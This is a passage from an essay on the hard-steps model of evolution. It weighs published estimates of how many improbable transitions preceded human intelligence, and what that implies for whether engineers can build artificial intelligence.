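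The reason is that a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the short time available. If step *i* has rate *r_i*, the probability density for its taking a time *t_i* is *r_i* e^(−*r_i* *t_i*), which is close to *r_i* as long as *r_i* *t_i* is small. The density for a whole sequence of durations is therefore close to the product of the rates, however the hour is divided. A step's difficulty affects how often people succeed, but not how long the successful ones spend on it. Hanson's simulations confirmed that the rule holds approximately for hard steps of unequal difficulty. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that the statistician David Aldous later extended the rule to branching paths. In Aldous's version, several developments are possible at each fork, and the first to occur determines which path evolution takes.

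Biologists have often inferred that life starts easily because it appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns that this inference is not valid in general, and the lock example shows why. If the origin of life was the first of four hard steps in a 5.5-billion-year window, its chance of occurring within the first 400 million years on a planet that later produced observers is 1 − (1 − 0.4/5.5)^4, or about 26%. If life starts very easily, the chance is close to 100%. Life's early appearance therefore favours an easy origin by a factor of about four at most, which is evidence but far from decisive.

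The same mathematics works well in medicine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that cancer researchers have used it since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and the expected wait for each is much longer than a human life. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because a body has some 3 × 10^13 cells, any of which might complete the sequence. The risk grows with age according to the power law, and researchers sometimes infer the number of mutations from that growth. They can also study people who never get cancer, but nobody has yet studied a planet where evolution stalled.

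### Estimates of the number of steps

In early work, Hanson estimated that there were seven to nine hard steps. The model implies that hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, so he searched the fossil record for major innovations at roughly equal intervals and settled on a typical interval of 0.3 billion years. The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable should then also be about 0.3 billion years, well short of the billion or so predicted by climate models.

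Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, took account of the shorter window and raised the estimate to between four and eight. He favoured a sequence of six:

1. the origin of life
2. photosynthetic bacteria, about 3.5 billion years ago
3. complex cells with nuclei, at least 1.8 and perhaps 2.5 billion years ago
4. sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago
5. large animals, about 0.6 billion years ago
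6. our own civilisation.

If life began on Earth, it probably appeared too quickly to count as a hard step, which leaves five. Carter kept the origin of life as a sixth because life may have begun on Mars, where conditions were favourable earlier, and travelled here on meteorites. He thought two steps would be a better guess if Earth had 2 billion years or more left.

Other estimates are similar. Watson, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, estimates fewer than ten steps, with a best guess of four. Watson's window runs from 4 billion years ago to a billion years from now. We appeared four-fifths of the way through it, which is where four steps would put us on average. McCabe and Lucas, mathematicians at the University of Portsmouth, also considered the dates of earlier transitions and found that five steps fitted best, while a seven-step version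 fitted poorly.

Hanson and colleagues show how much the estimated number of hard steps, *n*, depends on which interval is used. Each interval should average *T*/(*n* + 1), and they take *T* to be 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years remaining give *n* = 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9. The 0.4 billion years before life appeared give 12.5, but because the date of life's appearance is uncertain, this estimate could be anywhere from 5.7 to 26. They suggest a middle estimate of at least six.

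I would put more weight on 3.9 than on 12.5, because the higher figure assumes that the origin of life was a hard step.

Even 3.9 is only a rough guide. The intervals in this model vary by about as much as their average length, so a single interval is weak evidence about *n*.

The start of the window is also disputed. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, which the atmosphere has held for only about the last billion years. If the window opened then and closes a billion years from now, we arrived in the middle of it, and Carter's original one or two steps would be enough. Carter replied that living things produced the oxygen, so its late arrival was probably the result of a hard step and not an outside delay. Other critics argued in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. Hanson answered in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the even spacing of the great transitions, and the similar time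 left in the window, would then be a remarkable coincidence. The spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hanson originally picked out transitions that were roughly evenly spaced, but the time left does not depend on that choice.

### Catastrophes and dead ends

The model assumes that a completed step is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that carries an innovation, and the innovation would have to evolve again. Success then requires completing the vulnerable steps and avoiding such a disaster until intelligence appears. This makes long gaps between the vulnerable steps less likely, so they tend to cluster on successful planets, and an estimate that assumes even spacing will undercount them.

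Shulman and Bostrom accept this but think the effect is modest. A longer gap gives disasters more time to strike, but it also gives the hard steps more time to happen. If disasters strike at a rate *m*, the chance of avoiding them for a time *t* is e^(−*mt*), while the chance of completing *n* steps grows as *t^n*. The product keeps rising until *t* = *n*/*m*. With three vulnerable steps and one such disaster every billion years, it peaks at 3 billion years, so the steps need not be crowded. If disasters are much more frequent, the product peaks much sooner and the objection is stronger.

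*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) presents a model with six hard steps, each with an expected wait of a thousand planetary lifetimes. In one version, a catastrophe during the first two steps sends life back to the beginning, but later life is immune. Five catastrophes per planetary lifetime, or about one every 1.1 billion years for Earth, make little difference. At a hundred per lifetime, or one every 55 million years, the first two steps happen almost together, and the history looks like one with only four hard steps. A fast origin of life could therefore conceal more than one hard step.

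In another version, more complex life is more vulnerable to catastrophes, so the steps come faster and faster towards the present. This matters for the evolutionary argument because evenly spaced steps would put only one or two hard steps in the last 500 million years, when large brains evolved, whereas this version allows more.

How seriously to take this depends on how often disasters undid a step. A mass extinction does not undo a step if some lineage with the innovation survives. Gamma-ray bursts are one possible cause. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall cite estimates that range from one burst-induced mass extinction every 170 million years to one every 13.8 billion years, and they put the chance of a burst that sterilises the planet below 10^-7 per billion years. On these figures, a burst is very unlikely to cause a complete reset, but it could still wipe out complex life, which is more fragile.

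Catastrophes could also be the reason for delay that Carter could not think of. According to the neocatastrophism hypothesis, intelligence evolves fairly easily when left undisturbed, but frequent disasters across the galaxy held it back until recently. If so, we could have arrived late even though the expected time for intelligence to evolve undisturbed is much shorter than the window.

Some obstacles don't affect the timing of evolutionary steps. Hanson and colleagues call a step "try-once" if it succeeds or fails immediately and allows no second attempt. Such a step can make success arbitrarily improbable without changing the *T^n* law. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but few designs can develop into a human-level brain, and whichever design appears first occupies the available niches and shuts out the rest. Most planets would then get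 stuck with an unsuitable design, while those that started with a suitable one would have the same evolutionary timeline as ours. Engineers working on artificial intelligence might run into similar dead ends, although they can abandon a design and start again more easily than evolution can.

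## Evidence that can still separate easy from hard evolution

We cannot detect a dead end of this kind from dates, but we might from other animals. Given that we exist, we were bound to find every change that intelligence requires in our own history, but we need not have found that any of these changes had happened twice, or that animals outside our ancestry had become clever too. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look to convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages.

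Suppose an ability takes an average of *β* years to appear on a planet once its prerequisites are in place, and that it has appeared once, in our own line. The chance that it also appears in some other line within a time *τ* is 1 − e^(−*τ*/*β*). If *β* is a tenth of *τ*, a second appearance is practically certain. If *β* is a thousand times *τ*, the chance is about one in a thousand, and it approaches zero as *β* grows. A second appearance is therefore strong evidence against very long waiting times, whereas a single appearance in our own line is not.

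### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools, learn from experience and communicate by sight.

Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection. According to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, they are comparable to the non-human great apes.

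Several lineages separately evolved from a wormlike ancestor into animals with complex learning, memory and tool use, so this path probably did not require extraordinary luck. Our credence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our credences in all the particular ways it could be hard, so ruling out some of them lowers the total. How far it falls depends on how likely we thought it was that the difficulty lay in this stretch of evolution.

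### What convergence cannot rule out

These animals could all have inherited the same lucky trait from a common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution may have been arbitrarily improbable. That ancestor may also have had less obvious advantages. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies are built very differently, but all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure inherited mechanism might underlie both octopus and human intelligence.

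Biologists call such shared foundations deep homology. In a 2022 exchange of letters with Robin Hanson in the journal Inference, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver describes a continuing debate over whether apparent convergence reflects deep homology or a universal selection pressure towards intelligence. Lineweaver rejects a universal pressure.

The lineages also share a planet. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs made room for large-brained birds and mammals, crows and elephants benefited from it, as we did. Engineers do not need an asteroid to build AI, so this kind of luck matters little to them, but luck in the design of the first neurons would matter more. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that they may still miss something subtle.

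Animal brains also may not work in a way that could be extended to human-level thought. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn their algorithms into a general intelligence. If octopus brains are limited in the same way, we can learn little from their evolution about the evolution of our own. Shulman concludes in the lecture slides that a hard step may separate crows and octopuses from us, or that the ancestral brain may have been of a rare, extensible kind. It is also possible that neither is true and human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such beginnings.

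No second species has reached the human level, but this may not favour a hard step. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach that level usually does the same, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

This pre-emption cannot explain what happened before we arrived. Lineweaver points out that evolution ran for tens of millions of years on isolated continents without human ancestors, and nothing like us appeared there. That is good evidence against intelligence evolving quickly from an ordinary mammal or bird, but weaker evidence for a hard step, because a hard step's expected waiting time would have to be billions of years.

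### How many hard steps could be recent

The hard-steps model adds a limit of its own. Suppose that *n* hard steps filled the 4.4 billion years up to the present and that we have just completed the last one. The other *n* − 1 are then spread evenly and independently over the whole period, so the chance that none of them falls in the last *s* billion years is

(1 − *s*/4.4)^(*n*−1).

For the 560 million years since our ancestors split from those of octopuses, the result is about 66% with four steps and 44% with seven. For the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, it is more than 99% in both cases. These percentages are calculated from the model, and they would be lower if catastrophes had crowded the later steps together. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that we can be confident that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees.

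The calculation assumes that we have just completed a hard step, which may have been the one that produced human minds. The model limits how many hard steps are recent, but a single step could still have been so hard that evolution would fail to complete it on almost every planet.

In an online discussion of the 2012 paper, a reader asked why a small number of recent steps should count against extreme difficulty. One author replied that people might have assigned substantial probability to hundreds of hard innovations in a row, such as in the design of the brain. The model rules out almost all of those scenarios, which raises the probability that intelligence is easy. Having fewer hard innovations to reproduce also makes engineers more likely to succeed.

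Another commenter objected that the model also counts against long chains of easy steps, so it was not obvious that it supported easy intelligence overall. The author then started from the assumption that we already believe intelligence arises in fewer than 1% of star systems like ours. In that case there must be obstacles somewhere, but under the model, few of them can have come after the first brains, and fewer still after the first primates. Engineers should therefore find the obstacles easier to get around than we would otherwise have expected.

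This second answer is better because it works even if evolution was hard, provided that most of the difficulty lay in things engineers can skip, such as the origin of cells. It is still a claim about what is likely, and a single very hard step in the human line would defeat it.

### Four transitions and their expected times

All of this assumes that there were hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) examines that assumption using dates from the fossil record and the date of our own arrival. It estimates how long we should expect each of four transitions to take: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

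They began with priors that assumed no knowledge of even the order of magnitude of each transition's expected time. It could be anything from 10^-14 billion years, roughly the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria, to 10^10 billion years, with every tenfold range equally probable. They then updated these priors on the dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where all the transitions happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

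The correction explains much of the result. As in Carter's model, very low rates cancel out once we consider only the planets that succeed, so the dates can be evidence against fast transitions but cannot distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones.

With all four transitions included, and life beginning 3.8 billion years ago, 0.03% of the final probability went to rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. About 89% went to rates that would make the chance less than 10^-24, too low to expect even one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

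Some of this pessimism came from the priors, which alone put 82% of the probability on chances below 1% and 29% on chances below 10^-24. They allowed each of four transitions to take up to 10^10 billion years, so at least one was likely to be very slow. Adding the dates raised the 82% to 99.97%, mainly by excluding fast transitions. The upper limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call arbitrary, almost entirely determines how far the expected times extend beyond Earth's lifetime.

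They calculated that the conclusion would change only if that limit on a transition's expected time were about 10 billion years or lower. Half of the probability would then favour a better than 1% chance of intelligence. They consider such a limit unreasonable, because a transition that requires one exact combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. Language might be an example, if it depended on a particular set of mutations that were useless separately. Other researchers think natural selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye, in which case the wait could have been much shorter.

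Someone who accepts the result can still believe that artificial intelligence is feasible. Engineers do not need to reproduce the origin of life, complex cells or sex, and we cannot tell from the dates that intelligence was the slowest of the four steps.

### Late arrival without hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps and that we arrived late because Earth was unsuitable for us until then. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and Mills and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere reliably held that much only from about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need even more, about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed far less.

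If the steps were easy, we might expect each to have happened more than once. Mills and colleagues reply that some may have, but in lineages that later died out. Plants and algae descend from cells that took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same independently about 100 million years ago, but biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have recognised them as a separate case.

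Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have filled the niche and kept competitors out, or altered the environment so much that nothing could repeat the step. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life began. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives before our own species displaced them. Tool use, communication and learning across generations all exist in other animals.

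These are possible explanations, and Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires that oxygen was likely to rise in the time available. If that rise was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological, and engineers trying to build AI could ignore them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that vertebrates could not colonise the land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonised the land about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made fast transitions more probable, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates at which intelligence has less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving. The 60% figure again depends on their very wide priors.

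If oxygen opened the window for humans 400 million years ago and the window will close in a billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through it. By the power law, 29% of planets that complete one hard step within such a window would do so this early, compared with 8% for two steps and 2% for three. A late window therefore removes the need for a recent hard step but does not rule one out.

Hanson grants that each known transition might have been delayed until the environment was right. But if civilisations are common on planets like ours, we need to explain why we see none. Hanson argues that Mills and colleagues would then have to posit an enormous obstacle between our present stage and visible expansion into space, a possibility they do not explore.

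### Two compromises

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the environmental delays but keeps the hard steps. If the delays total *Δ*, the average time at which the last of *n* steps happens becomes

(*nT* + *Δ*)/(*n* + 1).

With a 5.7-billion-year window and 1.5 billion years of delays, Watson's best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. The candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates us from other animals.

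This would be good news for engineers, except that the third candidate is what they are trying to build. But the case for counting it as a hard step is weak. Watson's reason is that a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Yet even if the expected wait were only 500 million years, which is much too short for a hard step, there would still be a 37% chance (e^-1) that no such species arose in that time.

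Telescopes may settle part of the disagreement. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among sufficiently old Earth-like planets. Finding oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence against Watson's prediction, although this evidence would concern the evolution of photosynthesis, not of brains.

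Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, respond to Mills and colleagues by arguing for two hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. They write this as *I* = *f*(*C*) and *C* = *g*(*I*), where *C* is the code and *I* is the interpreter. Evolution has to reach a pair that satisfies both equations, and they conjecture that only narrow paths lead there.

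If they are right about language, the recent hard step may be real. But engineers might not have to repeat it, because they can train a machine on languages that people already speak and write.

### What engineers have already built

The history of evolution is evidence about how hard the problems of AI are. Shulman distinguishes this evidence from evidence about how good engineers are at solving them, which comes from the engineers' past progress. That progress is now considerable, and includes AI systems that write working software and prove mathematical theorems.

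Such achievements support the conclusion of the evolutionary argument without using its premise about evolution. They also avoid the selection effect, because if AI research had stalled decades ago, we would still exist and would have noticed. Progress is therefore evidence that engineers can find workable designs for at least some demanding kinds of reasoning.

It is much weaker evidence that such designs are easy to evolve. Engineers choose a goal, measure how far a system falls short of it, and adjust the system to reduce the error. They also train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains much of what evolved minds have worked out. Natural selection had no such goal and no such writing to draw on. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard to evolve but relatively easy for a modern civilisation to produce. Intelligence could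 be another. Even if it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, the people on one of those planets might build it within a few generations of inventing the computer.
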